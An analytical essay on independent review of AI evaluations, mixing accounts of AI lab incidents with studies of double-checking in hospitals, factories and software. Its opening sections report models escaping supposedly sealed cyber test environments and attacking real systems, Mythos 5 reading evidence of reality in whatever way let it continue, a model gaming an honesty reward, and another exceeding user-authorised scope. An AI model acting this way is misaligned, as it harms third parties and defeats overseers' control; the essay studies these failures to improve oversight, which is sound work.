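- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had told all three models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had known about the open connection.

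Irregular supplied an environment that Anthropic assumed was sealed. Anthropic supplied a model without safeguards and a prompt that repeated this assumption. Either company could have tested the connection before the first run.

Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an assessment that involves thousands of simulations. Its engineers normally check that the companies they invent don't share a name with a real company or website, but in this case they missed a little-known domain. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressures, and said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. These statements are the most direct evidence in any of these cases that haste contributed to a lapse. It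 is unclear whether Irregular or its customers set the deadlines.

The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, but nobody noticed any of the incidents until July. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On July 23, Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations and began a review of its transcripts that covered 141,006 runs. It had identified the first three incidents by the next day.

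If two days were enough to find incidents going back to April, the effort of looking can't have been the main obstacle. Presumably both companies thought an open connection so unlikely that even a very easy check seemed unnecessary. Several checks were possible. The effort figures below are rough estimates, except in the last row.

| Possible check | Effort | What it would probably have found |
|---|---|---|
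| Try to reach an outside address from the test machine before the first run | Minutes per environment | The open connection |
| Look up the fictional company's name as a web domain before each run | Minutes per scenario | The matching domain, but not the open connection |
| Raise an alarm when a supposedly sealed network sends traffic outside | Some software, and someone to answer the alarm | The first contact with the internet |
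| Read a random 10% of transcripts afterwards | About 14,000 transcripts | A 47% chance of drawing at least one of the six harmful runs |
| Search all the transcripts with an AI agent | Two days to the first three incidents | Three incidents, but not the fourth |

Sampling does badly here because harm occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them, reviewers would have needed to sample about 55,000 transcripts, or 39% of the total, and would still have had to recognise the harm when they read it. Anthropic nevertheless relied mostly on sampling. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Testing the connection would have worked much better, because it was open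 whether or not a model misused it.

Irregular points out that monitoring is hard when models are supposed to attack things, because ordinary security software flags most of their legitimate activity. This is a fair objection to software that judges the attacks, but it applies less to a sealed network, where any outside traffic means something has gone wrong. Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, and an alarm triggered by any outside traffic would be useless in those tests.

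The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a test of that kind in the same month. OpenAI (2026) described it on August 4 because two of the 19 incidents involved its model GPT‑5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models live internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them exactly how they were allowed to use it. The test began on July 25. On July 28, security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. By then, some of the models' actions had gone outside the permitted scope. The monitoring did not prevent this, but it revealed the problem within three days, compared with about six months at Irregular.

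### Four customers and one vendor

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet and exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. Meta confirmed an incident in early August. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined at that point to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients. The flaw had also affected Google. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google had been the last of four laboratories to disclose a breach, and that Irregular regarded all four breaches as one issue.

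Four well-resourced companies had thus used the same vendor, so the failure had a common outside cause. There is no sign that any of them found the open connection before July. A vendor's list of clients is good evidence that somebody has examined its work only if the clients test what they receive, and each of these companies may have supposed that the others did.

Efforts to trace where the checks lapsed have not got very far. Irregular attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic counted a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported complaints from security experts that Irregular had left key questions unanswered, and noted that the company gave no total number of incidents. Anthropic followed a "blameless" postmortem process and approached the fixes as if it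 alone were responsible. That probably made its staff more willing to talk, but it also means outsiders still can't tell which company, if either, had agreed to verify that the network was sealed.

An independent investigation may settle the matter. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, initially for eight weeks and with wide access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote for METR in October about a different subject, and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. (METR now also has employee-like access to Anthropic, under a separate arrangement that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes.)

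METR's involvement was useful before the investigation had produced anything. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic discovered a set that its July search had missed. The set contained the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar severity.

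The company also set rules for every partner organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test network must have no internet access, and the partner should verify this before each evaluation. The partner should also have the model try to escape under close supervision. It should confirm that the challenge has a solution, since models that cannot complete a task often look for another way. Evaluators should monitor runs live and end any run that goes out of scope.

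One rule is that evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the first sentence still applies, but the second is false and may persuade the model that a real website is part of the simulation.

Anthropic has resumed outside cyber evaluations under these rules and also follows them internally. It has also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Irregular said it would recheck names and settings before each run, have people read more of the logs, and set up a team to challenge its assumptions. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

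The weak point in the new rules is that the partner verifies its own network. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. How much that work helps depends largely on whether it includes a receiving check, in which Anthropic's own staff test the connection.

### Weak warnings about Mythos 5

Anthropic's own checks before release had also failed to reveal how Mythos 5 might behave on an open network. In July the company understated this, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had repeatedly stated in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

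Researchers had in the meantime gone back to points in the Mythos 5 transcript, edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, and run the model again from there. It acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that it had been reckless. (The same reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors in a later test.)

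The audits before release had missed this because they had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic has since added one. In the simulated version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

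Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on a few exercises designed to teach it to respect limits, such as tasks with a real obstacle, where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second was trained without these exercises, which staff suspected of making the model lazy, and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Its slightly worse results on the alignment evaluations were a faint warning, but they were within the variation Anthropic had seen between past runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake, and thinks this likely contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

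The decision resembles OpenAI's with GPT‑4o. In both cases, the company had weak evidence of a problem and strong evidence that people liked the model, and it went with what people liked. But a rule that blocks any version with a lower score would not be a sensible remedy. If two versions are equally safe, the newer one will score lower by chance about half the time, so the rule would often block versions that are no less safe than the ones before them.

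It would be better to run the same evaluations many more times on both versions to find out whether the difference is real. That might not have been enough for Mythos 5, since the existing evaluations did not cover the situation in which it went wrong. Past variation between runs is also less reassuring than it seems. If Anthropic meant variation between training runs, that was a reason to doubt that removing the exercises had caused the lower score, but not to doubt that the second version, which Anthropic meant to release, was slightly worse.

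Another lapse at Anthropic was less conspicuous but closer to a team approving work without proper scrutiny. Models learn from many *training environments*, which are tasks that are scored automatically. Some have defects that let a model score well by cheating. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged suspect environments for human review, but reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false positives. As a result, those flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

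By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and required owners to fix any with problems. Over 10% of the environments in use turned out to have a defect, from broken tasks to opportunities for cheating.

Anthropic has not said why the reviewers dismissed the flags. They may have been under pressure to get the environments through review quickly. But if most earlier flags had been false alarms, dismissing the next one after a brief look would have been a natural mistake even for a reviewer with plenty of time. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and also wants to make the monitors more precise, which fits either explanation. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many flags each reviewer handled in a day and how many of the earlier ones had been wrong.

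### Testing against a launch date

According to Futurism's summary of a 2024 *Washington Post* report, the newspaper's sources said that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of the original GPT‑4o into a single week so that it could launch the model in May. Members of the safety team felt under pressure to hurry, and one person complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

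A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety, though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees. A member of the preparedness team, which tests for severe risks, thought the team had had enough time because it had rehearsed the tests beforehand. But this person accepted that the schedule had been squeezed, and recalled staff saying afterwards that they should not do it again.

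These accounts can be reconciled, because a team can complete every planned test in a week and still have no time to follow up an odd result or repeat a test that went wrong. The party is weak evidence by itself, since companies have to arrange events in advance. The important question is whether anyone could have delayed the launch if the tests had gone badly. Once a date is fixed, a team loses more credit for holding back the work, which makes checking less worthwhile by the earlier inequality.

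In April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

That answer may well be right for some tests. A benchmark that needed a month of human effort in 2023 may take an afternoon once it is automated. Automation helps less with expert testers, who need time to notice something and more time to work out what it is. The GPT‑4o testers who felt that the update was slightly off had noticed something but had not yet worked out what it was. OpenAI has not said how long they had, so we cannot know whether another week would have helped them.

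Neither report identifies a particular fault that got through because the tests were short, so there is no case in which to ask whether someone noticed a fault and was overruled. In 2024, staff objected to the schedule, and OpenAI kept to it. To judge whether shorter testing weakened the checks, an outsider would need to know how many hours people spent testing each model, which planned tests they dropped, and whether OpenAI released the same version they tested.

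### Work that a check did stop

Companies do sometimes stop work because of what a check finds. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and was adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point.

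A more consequential example came in September. Reuters (2026) relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned plans to release its model GPT‑6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. The testers found the fault before release, and the finding reached the people responsible for the launch, who held the model back.

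The decision is consistent with OpenAI's May 2025 promise to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. It is only weak evidence that OpenAI is keeping that promise, because a model that exceeds its authority is a security risk as well as unpleasant to use, and OpenAI already allowed safety findings to stop a release.

The timing also matters, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, and another such escape would have been very easy to trace and extremely expensive. Almost any team would then have had reason to check carefully, and almost any executive to listen. The GPT‑4o testers, by contrast, were raising a vague worry about a problem that had not yet embarrassed anyone. It would be more informative to know how OpenAI now handles a finding like theirs, and what relationship the team that tested Astra has to the team that wanted to launch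 it.

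## Deciding what the second checker may see

At every handoff, somebody has to decide how much of the first team's work the second team may see. The first team can pass on its verdict with the work, record its verdict but withhold it until the second team has recorded its own, or pass on only raw evidence, such as transcripts without scores.

A second team that receives only raw evidence makes a blind check, but it still depends on the tests the first team chose to run. If nobody had asked GPT‑4o the kind of question that brings out flattery, a second team could have read every transcript and found none.

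Hiding the first team's report may not make a check blind either. If the first team can hold releases, the second team knows that any release it receives has passed the first review. In the earlier example, 20% of releases have a serious fault and the first team misses 20% of those, so under 5% of the releases it passes are faulty. The second team then has much less reason to look hard. For the check to be blind, the second team has to receive every candidate, including those the first team wants to hold.

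### How people use a verdict they can see

The most direct evidence comes from laboratory experiments at the Technische Universität Berlin. In *Sequential human redundancy* (2022), Cymek and Manzey had people check the quality of chemicals in a simulated plant while doing two other tasks. Some checked alone, and others believed they were the first or second member of a pair. The second checker saw the first checker's ratings in only one of the two experiments. The ratings showed only whether a product was deficient, so to confirm a rating, the second checker had to check all of the product's parameters again.

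*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that nobody in the blind experiment made less effort than people working alone. When second checkers saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they did much less checking, and they did not spend the time they saved on the tasks that were theirs alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports that they checked less and less as they learned that their partner was almost always right, and so missed more of the partner's few errors than solo checkers did. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments, so forwarding the ratings wasted only part of the second checker's value.

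Cymek then tried the same comparison with a single task. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E hidden among visual noise and letter Fs. A tenth of the images contained targets, 36 in total. A coloured frame put participants under mild time pressure. In the blind experiment, 60 people worked either alone, as the first inspector, or as the second. In the other, 57 people worked in the same roles, but the second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had made.

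| | Second inspector blind | Second inspector shown marks |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found working alone | 40% | 36% |
| Targets found by first inspectors | 50% | 44% |
| Targets found by second inspectors | 46% | 34% |
| Targets found by at least one of a pair | 71% | 67% |
| False alarms per pair | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Search time per image, both inspectors together | 15.3 seconds | 16.0 seconds |

The detection rates in the right-hand column cover only the last quarter of the images, for a reason explained below. None of the differences between individuals' detection rates was statistically significant. Second inspectors who saw marks spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone (7.6 seconds). Some of the gap between first and second inspectors may exist because first inspectors worked harder when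 they knew a partner would see their marks.

Cymek concludes that neither arrangement was clearly better for the pair as a whole. One reason for caution is that no pair in the second experiment actually worked together. The marks came from a script that found every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last. Cymek calculated the pairs' 67% by combining first inspectors, who saw no marks, with second inspectors, who saw none in that quarter either. The sudden absence of marks may well have alerted the second inspectors, since they searched slightly more of each image towards the end. A real colleague who starts missing things usually still finds some, so her partner would get less warning.

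Participants in the earlier study were also busier, and Cymek suggests that this is why it found a larger loss. An evaluator who is preparing the next model's tests while she checks this one has a workload more like that of the participants in the chemical plant study than that of the participants who had one task in a quiet room.

How good the first checker seems also matters. Cymek describes an older experiment in which people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In another study, inspectors looked for flaws in images of a copper component. Telling them that their partner was very experienced did not change how many flaws they found, apparently because they could see that the partner had found only 66%. Passing on the first team's verdict is therefore most likely to weaken the second check when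 the first team rarely makes mistakes.

A manager would find it hard to spot this from a log of the hours a team worked or the transcripts it opened. In the 2023 experiment, 42 students inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of them received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot was right about 95% of the time but missed five defects. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of every board, took their time and reported making a lot of effort.

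Seeing an earlier answer can also help. The University of Marburg's *New publication on sequential collaboration* (2024) describes two experiments in which people made judgments one after another. Those who saw the previous judgment and could change it or leave it as it was were the most accurate. Those who saw it but had to give a new one were less accurate, and those who judged independently were the least accurate.

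An earlier estimate contains useful information even when it is somewhat wrong, so it may be sensible to show the second checker a forecast of, say, how much a model would help a novice with laboratory work. It is much less sensible to share the outcome of a search for dangerous behaviour before somebody else repeats the search. A verdict of "no problems found" contains very little information about where a hidden problem might be, and mostly gives the second checker a reason to stop looking.

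### Double checks in hospitals

Children's hospitals have required second checks of medicines for decades. In an independent double check, each nurse works out separately whether the drug, the dose and the patient are right. In a primed double check, the second nurse hears or sees the first nurse's answer beforehand. For example, the first nurse might hold up a syringe and say what is in it.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, measured how often nurses did independent and primed double checks. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses carried out more than 90% of the double checks that hospital rules required, but only about 1% were independent. Primed double checks did not significantly reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each double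 check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

This is strong evidence that a compliance figure can be almost useless as a measure of independent checking. It is weaker evidence that primed checks do nothing, because the researchers didn't assign the checks at random and nurses skipped fewer than a tenth of the required ones, which left a small comparison group. It can't establish how well independent checks work, because one per cent of the doses would be about fifty at most, far too few for a study of rare errors.

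When nurses double-checked without being required to, errors were less likely and less serious. Perhaps those nurses wanted a second opinion and listened to it, or perhaps nurses who volunteer for extra checks are more careful anyway. Either explanation gives a laboratory reason to doubt that making a second sign-off compulsory is enough to get independent checking.

Other studies don't settle whether double checks reduce errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double checks, one found no association and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, agreed that good studies were lacking, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks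 Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* argued that hospitals should go on using independent checks judiciously. That seems right, because nurses rarely perform the checks independently, so the lack of evidence is a poor argument against independence.

Even where double checks work, the benefit may be small for the effort. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a survey study, cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses under single checking and 2.12 under double checking. That is a 29% reduction, but less than one error prevented per 1,000 doses. If each double check took as long as those that Westbrook's team timed, nurses would spend about 124 hours on checks for every error they prevented. This estimate is rough because the error rates and check times come from different hospitals and periods, but it suggests keeping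 time-consuming checks for the errors that would do the most harm.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, crowded medication rooms, heavy workloads, the lack of a free second nurse and a belief that the check was unnecessary all hindered independent checking. Nurses in one study knowingly skipped checks when the risk seemed low or they trusted a colleague's accuracy. The earlier inequality predicts that a team would do the same when p is small and c is large. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior nurse's work, and a junior evaluator may hesitate to question a verdict after seeing a famous colleague's name on it. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode-based audits improved adherence in some studies, but few researchers had evaluated them well.

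Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulties more closely in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study based on 230 hours of observation in three children's wards in the north of England. The wards' formal safeguards included checks on prescribing and giving medicines, but these did not fit the way staff worked. The rooms for preparing medicines were too small for the number of people who needed to use them. In one, a computer on a trolley took up one person's space, so two nurses could hardly work side by side. Staff prepared most medicines at the nurses' station instead, among ringing phones and questions from parents. Two nurses would find it hard to work out a dose separately under those conditions.

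Checkers' skill is a further problem. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) watched 86 pairs of hospital staff prepare morphine for a fictitious patient in a department that required independent double checks of opioids. They scored each double check on seven points, such as whether the pair confirmed the patient's identity and looked at the original prescription and the drug itself. The median pair did one of the seven. Only 29% of pairs looked at the original prescription and the drug, although both were in the room and two assessors were watching. A second checker who is given the raw evidence may therefore not use it, and she may need a procedure that she can't complete without it.

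### Inspection lines, software and railways

A different problem would remain even if every checker worked equally hard. When factories reinspect goods, later inspectors detect a smaller share of the faults that reach them, because earlier inspectors have removed most of the faults and people are bad at noticing things they rarely see. Drury and colleagues (1986) call this the fault rate effect in *The Two-Inspector Problem*.

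Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are faulty, and the first inspector finds and removes 80 of them. The second inspector then receives 920 items, of which 20, or about 2%, are faulty. If she receives the original 1,000 items instead, 10% are faulty and she is more likely to stay alert. This is a separate reason to give the second checker the work as it was before the first check. She will duplicate some effort, since the first inspector will already have found most of the faults she finds.

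Drury and colleagues modelled different ways of combining two inspectors. Two inspectors performed better than one, but the method of combining them changed the system's performance by only 5% to 10%. The model gave each inspector the best possible set of rewards and penalties for right and wrong calls. A laboratory whose teams earn credit for moving work forward doesn't meet that condition, so it can't conclude from the model that the method hardly matters.

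A field experiment in software gave a more discouraging result about adding reviewers. Over 18 months, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, varied how developers at Lucent Technologies inspected new code for a telephone-switching project. They randomly assigned 88 inspections to teams of one, two or four reviewers. Some code was inspected by a single team and some by two. When there were two teams, the programmer was either required to fix the problems the first team found before the second team started, or forbidden to fix them before then.

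None of these changes significantly affected how many defects the inspections found, but certain combinations greatly lengthened the time from finished code to finished repairs. The result is less decisive than it looks because nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the researchers had to compare defects found per thousand lines. They also spread only 88 inspections over seven arrangements, so they could have missed a moderate difference. And they noticed that inspectors often found completely different defects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a second inspector adds nothing. Perhaps each inspector found only a small share of the defects, and the variation between pieces of code hid the benefit of adding a second.

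Porter and colleagues also discuss the meetings where reviewers pool their findings. In one earlier industrial study, only about 5% of defects were first found at the meeting. In an experiment with graduate students, the gains from meetings were offset by defects that reviewers had noticed while preparing but never mentioned. If their verdicts will be compared, both checkers should therefore write them down before they talk.

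More recent railway research supports separate checking. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently identified them more accurately than pairs who checked together. Checking together differs from checking after seeing a verdict, but in both cases one person's opinion can influence the other's. Interruptions had no measurable effect, contrary to what many hospital staff believe, though half an hour in a simulator is much less tiring than a night shift on a ward.

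Cymek cites some field evidence too, from a Dutch study of breast-cancer screening. It found that when the second radiologist didn't know the first one's reading, cancer detection improved marginally and false alarms rose slightly. Together, the experiments favour blind checks when people are looking for hidden faults. The advantage is largest when the second checker is busy and the first is reliable, and it may be close to nothing when neither is true.

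### The price of a blind check

A second team that can't see the first team's findings will spend time rediscovering many of them. But forwarding the findings may save less time than managers expect. In Cymek's experiments, pairs who shared marks spent slightly more total time per image than blind pairs did. The second inspectors who saw marks were 0.6 seconds quicker than people working alone, but the first inspectors were 1.3 seconds slower, though neither difference was statistically significant. The repeated findings also have some value, because the overlap between two blind checks can be used to estimate how far their misses depend on each other.

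Lost context is a bigger problem. The first team may know that a tool in the test environment crashes every few hours and makes the model look as if it is evading its instructions. A second team that doesn't know this could waste days investigating the apparent evasion and block a sound release.

The remedy is to pass on facts and withhold conclusions, but the two can be hard to separate. "Ignore tasks 40 to 60, because the scoring is broken" sounds like a fact, and a team that accepts it will never look at those tasks. In the Irregular incidents, the statement that the network was sealed was passed on with the work in the same way. The second team should receive such a statement as a claim to test, along with a quick way to test it.

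Blind checking need not slow a release down, because a second team that doesn't need the first team's verdict can work at the same time. If the first check takes five days, the second takes four, and comparing the results takes one, blind checking takes six days, whereas two checks in sequence take nine. Delays tend to come from the comparison, since it requires busy people to meet, and Porter and colleagues observed that meetings are scheduled later as developers' calendars fill up.

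Blindness is hard to maintain in a small company. Evaluators eat lunch together and read the same message channels, so news of a serious finding will spread. Trying to prevent all such talk would be oppressive and probably wouldn't work. It is better to ask the second checker, when she records her verdict, whether she already knew the first team's verdict, and to treat the check as primed if she did.

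There is also little point in making every check blind. A blind repeat of a standard mathematics benchmark would probably yield the same score for twice the work. The effort is better spent where a miss would do great harm and where finding the fault depends on a person's attention, as when people read transcripts or judge how a model behaves.

### A sealed handoff for one evaluation

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new coding agent stays within the permissions its users give it. Team A has written 400 tasks that the agent could finish more easily by exceeding those permissions. Team B is the second checker, and a coordinator from neither team holds the sealed material. The procedure below is a proposal based on the evidence above, and no laboratory is known to have tested it in this form.

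| Material | When Team B receives it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model, with its standing instructions, tools and settings | At once |
| The question, and a written definition of an unauthorised action | At once |
| Warnings about anything that could harm staff or outsiders during testing | At once |
| Known defects in the test environment | At once, as claims to check |
| Team A's tasks and all its transcripts, including failed and abandoned runs, without scores | After Team B has written its own tasks |
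| Team A's scores, list of suspicious transcripts, explanations and draft summary | After Team B has recorded its verdict |
| The names of Team A's checkers and the hours they spent | After Team B has recorded its verdict |

The steps run as follows:

1. The coordinator gives both teams the same version of the model on the same day. Neither team can pass or hold it until both have reported, so Team B can't infer anything from its arrival.
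2. Team B writes 50 tasks of its own before it opens any of Team A's material. If it read Team A's tasks first, it would probably write similar ones.
3. Team A runs its 400 tasks, examines the results and lodges its verdict with the coordinator. The transcripts go to the coordinator as the runs finish, so that Team B doesn't have to wait for Team A's analysis.
4. Team B runs its own tasks and reads 100 of Team A's transcripts, which the coordinator picks at random. If 12 of the 400 contain an unauthorised action, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them is in the sample.
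5. Team B records whether it would pass or hold the model, or can't tell. It lists each suspicious transcript with the lines that caused concern and a confidence from 0 to 100, and says what it did not test.
6. Within one working day, the coordinator opens both verdicts together and sends them to both teams and to whoever decides on release.
7. The teams go through every transcript on which they disagree and write down a reason for each resolution. They may change their minds, but the original verdicts stay in the record.
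8. Only then does Team B read Team A's full report and look for weaknesses in the argument.

Step 5 requires line references because a checker can't supply them without opening the transcript. This serves the same purpose as making the second nurse read the prescription.

The confidence scores help reduce false holds. If a flag from either team is enough to stop a release, false alarms add up. In Cymek's blind experiment, pairs raised 3.0 false alarms and solo inspectors 1.6. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes experiments in which combining the judgments of two people who had worked independently increased detection of rare targets and reduced false alarms on harmless items. For borderline transcripts, the teams could therefore average their scores and investigate any transcript whose average is above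 an agreed level. A single confident report of a severe violation should still stop the release until someone has investigated it.

Step 8 adds a primed critique, like the one Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team made of the Opus 4.6 report. Because it comes last, it can't influence the blind verdict. Team A knows from the start that colleagues will read its reasoning and compare its verdict with another. This may encourage it to work harder, as Cymek's first inspectors seemed to. Individual feedback had a similar effect on people monitoring a machine together in Cymek's earlier *Redundant Automation Monitoring*.

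An exception for immediate danger needs to be in writing before the evaluation begins. If Team A finds such a danger, such as an agent reaching real systems outside the test, it tells everyone at once. The coordinator then records that Team B's check is primed, because Team B now knows about the finding, and Team B continues its check.

The other exception applies when Team B hasn't finished by the time the release decision is due. The coordinator then records that the second check is incomplete and lists the missing parts. The decision-maker must either wait for them or give a reason for going ahead without them. Team B should not be able to read Team A's verdict and add a signature, because the record would then show a second check that was not independent.

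## Testing whether a stage checks what it receives

A manager who suspects that a team approves work without looking can investigate in three ways. Reading the team's records takes a few hours. Asking other people to review a sample of the same work takes days. Planting faults in the work can take weeks of preparation, but it gives the clearest result because somebody knows in advance what the team should find. The two quicker methods mostly help the manager decide where to plant faults.

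### Warning signs in the records

One warning sign is that a team has held nothing for months. This means little for a team that reviews whole releases, since in the earlier example even a diligent team would hold only about one release in thirty. It means more for a team that reviews many small items. Suppose 10% of training environments arrive with a defect, roughly the share Anthropic found among those it was using in spring 2026, and a diligent reviewer catches 80% of the defects. She would send back 8% of what she receives, so she would have only a 5% chance of approving 36 in a row.

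Review times can also be too short for the material. A hundred transcripts of 5,000 words each take about 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves them after two hours has read about 6% of the text. Reading only part of it may have been reasonable. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, note that a single evaluation task can require 100 million to a billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and nobody can read that much. It is more useful to ask which parts the reviewer read and why she chose them than how long she took. A long review time proves little, as the circuit-board experiment showed.

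Comments that repeat the previous team's summary are suspicious too, especially if they repeat its mistakes. If Team A's summary reports 412 tasks, the results file contains 400, and Team B's approval also reports 412, Team B probably copied the number without opening the file. A comment with a detail that the summary lacks, such as a line in a particular transcript, is evidence that somebody looked at the underlying files.

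All these signs can have innocent explanations. The incoming work may be good, or the approval form may encourage people to paste in the summary. The signs are rules of thumb for choosing which stage to test, and a manager should not discipline anyone because of them.

### A blind review of a random sample

The next step is to draw a random sample of the items a stage has passed, mix in some that it held, and give them all to reviewers who don't know the verdicts. Any faults the reviewers find in the passed items are ones the stage missed, and the held items they judge sound give an estimate of its false holds.

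The most relevant official advice concerns transcripts of AI agents, the records of what an agent wrote and did during a test. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2026, CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommended a guide to which it had contributed, along with the UK AI Security Institute, METR and others. That guide, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), is *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. It explains how to build a *scanner*, an automated method of finding patterns in transcripts, and how to check the scanner against human judgement. Much of the procedure would work equally well for checking a team of people:

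- Sample from every kind of verdict, including items that nobody flagged, because misses can only be among those.
- Keep the raters blind to the earlier verdicts and to the result the researchers expect, and show them the items in random order.
- Use several raters for matters of judgement, such as whether an answer is harmful. One careful rater may be enough for a plain fact, such as whether a command failed.
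- Take extra samples of rare but important categories, and of suspicious cases such as a success in very few steps, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut.

Two reviewers who share an incomplete definition can agree almost perfectly and still miss the same faults, as the guide's own example shows. The researchers built a scanner to detect when a model refused a task, and its labels matched the human ones 99% of the time. In the results, however, they noticed that some models abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable. The definition of refusal had not covered this, so the researchers rewrote it.

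Dubois and colleagues call the right sample size an open question, but Mohl and colleagues offer a calculation for putting an upper limit on the violation rate. If human readers catch 80% of violations and find none in about 75 transcripts, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. At a rate of 5%, they would have a 4% chance of finding a violation in each transcript, so the chance of finding none in 75 would be 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%. A scanner that catches only half the violations would need about 120 transcripts to give the same confidence.

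A sample of this size is useless for very rare faults, such as the harmful runs in Anthropic's cyber evaluations. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from late 2025, warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour like cheating, and suggests using AI tools to choose transcripts for people to read. These tools vary widely in how much they catch. In tests by Mohl and colleagues, one scanner caught 93% of the cases where a model could pass by guessing, while another caught only 17% of tool failures. These figures may overstate the scanners' performance, because the human graders could see the scanners' output when they judged the same transcripts. This primed their checks, which Dubois's team advises against.

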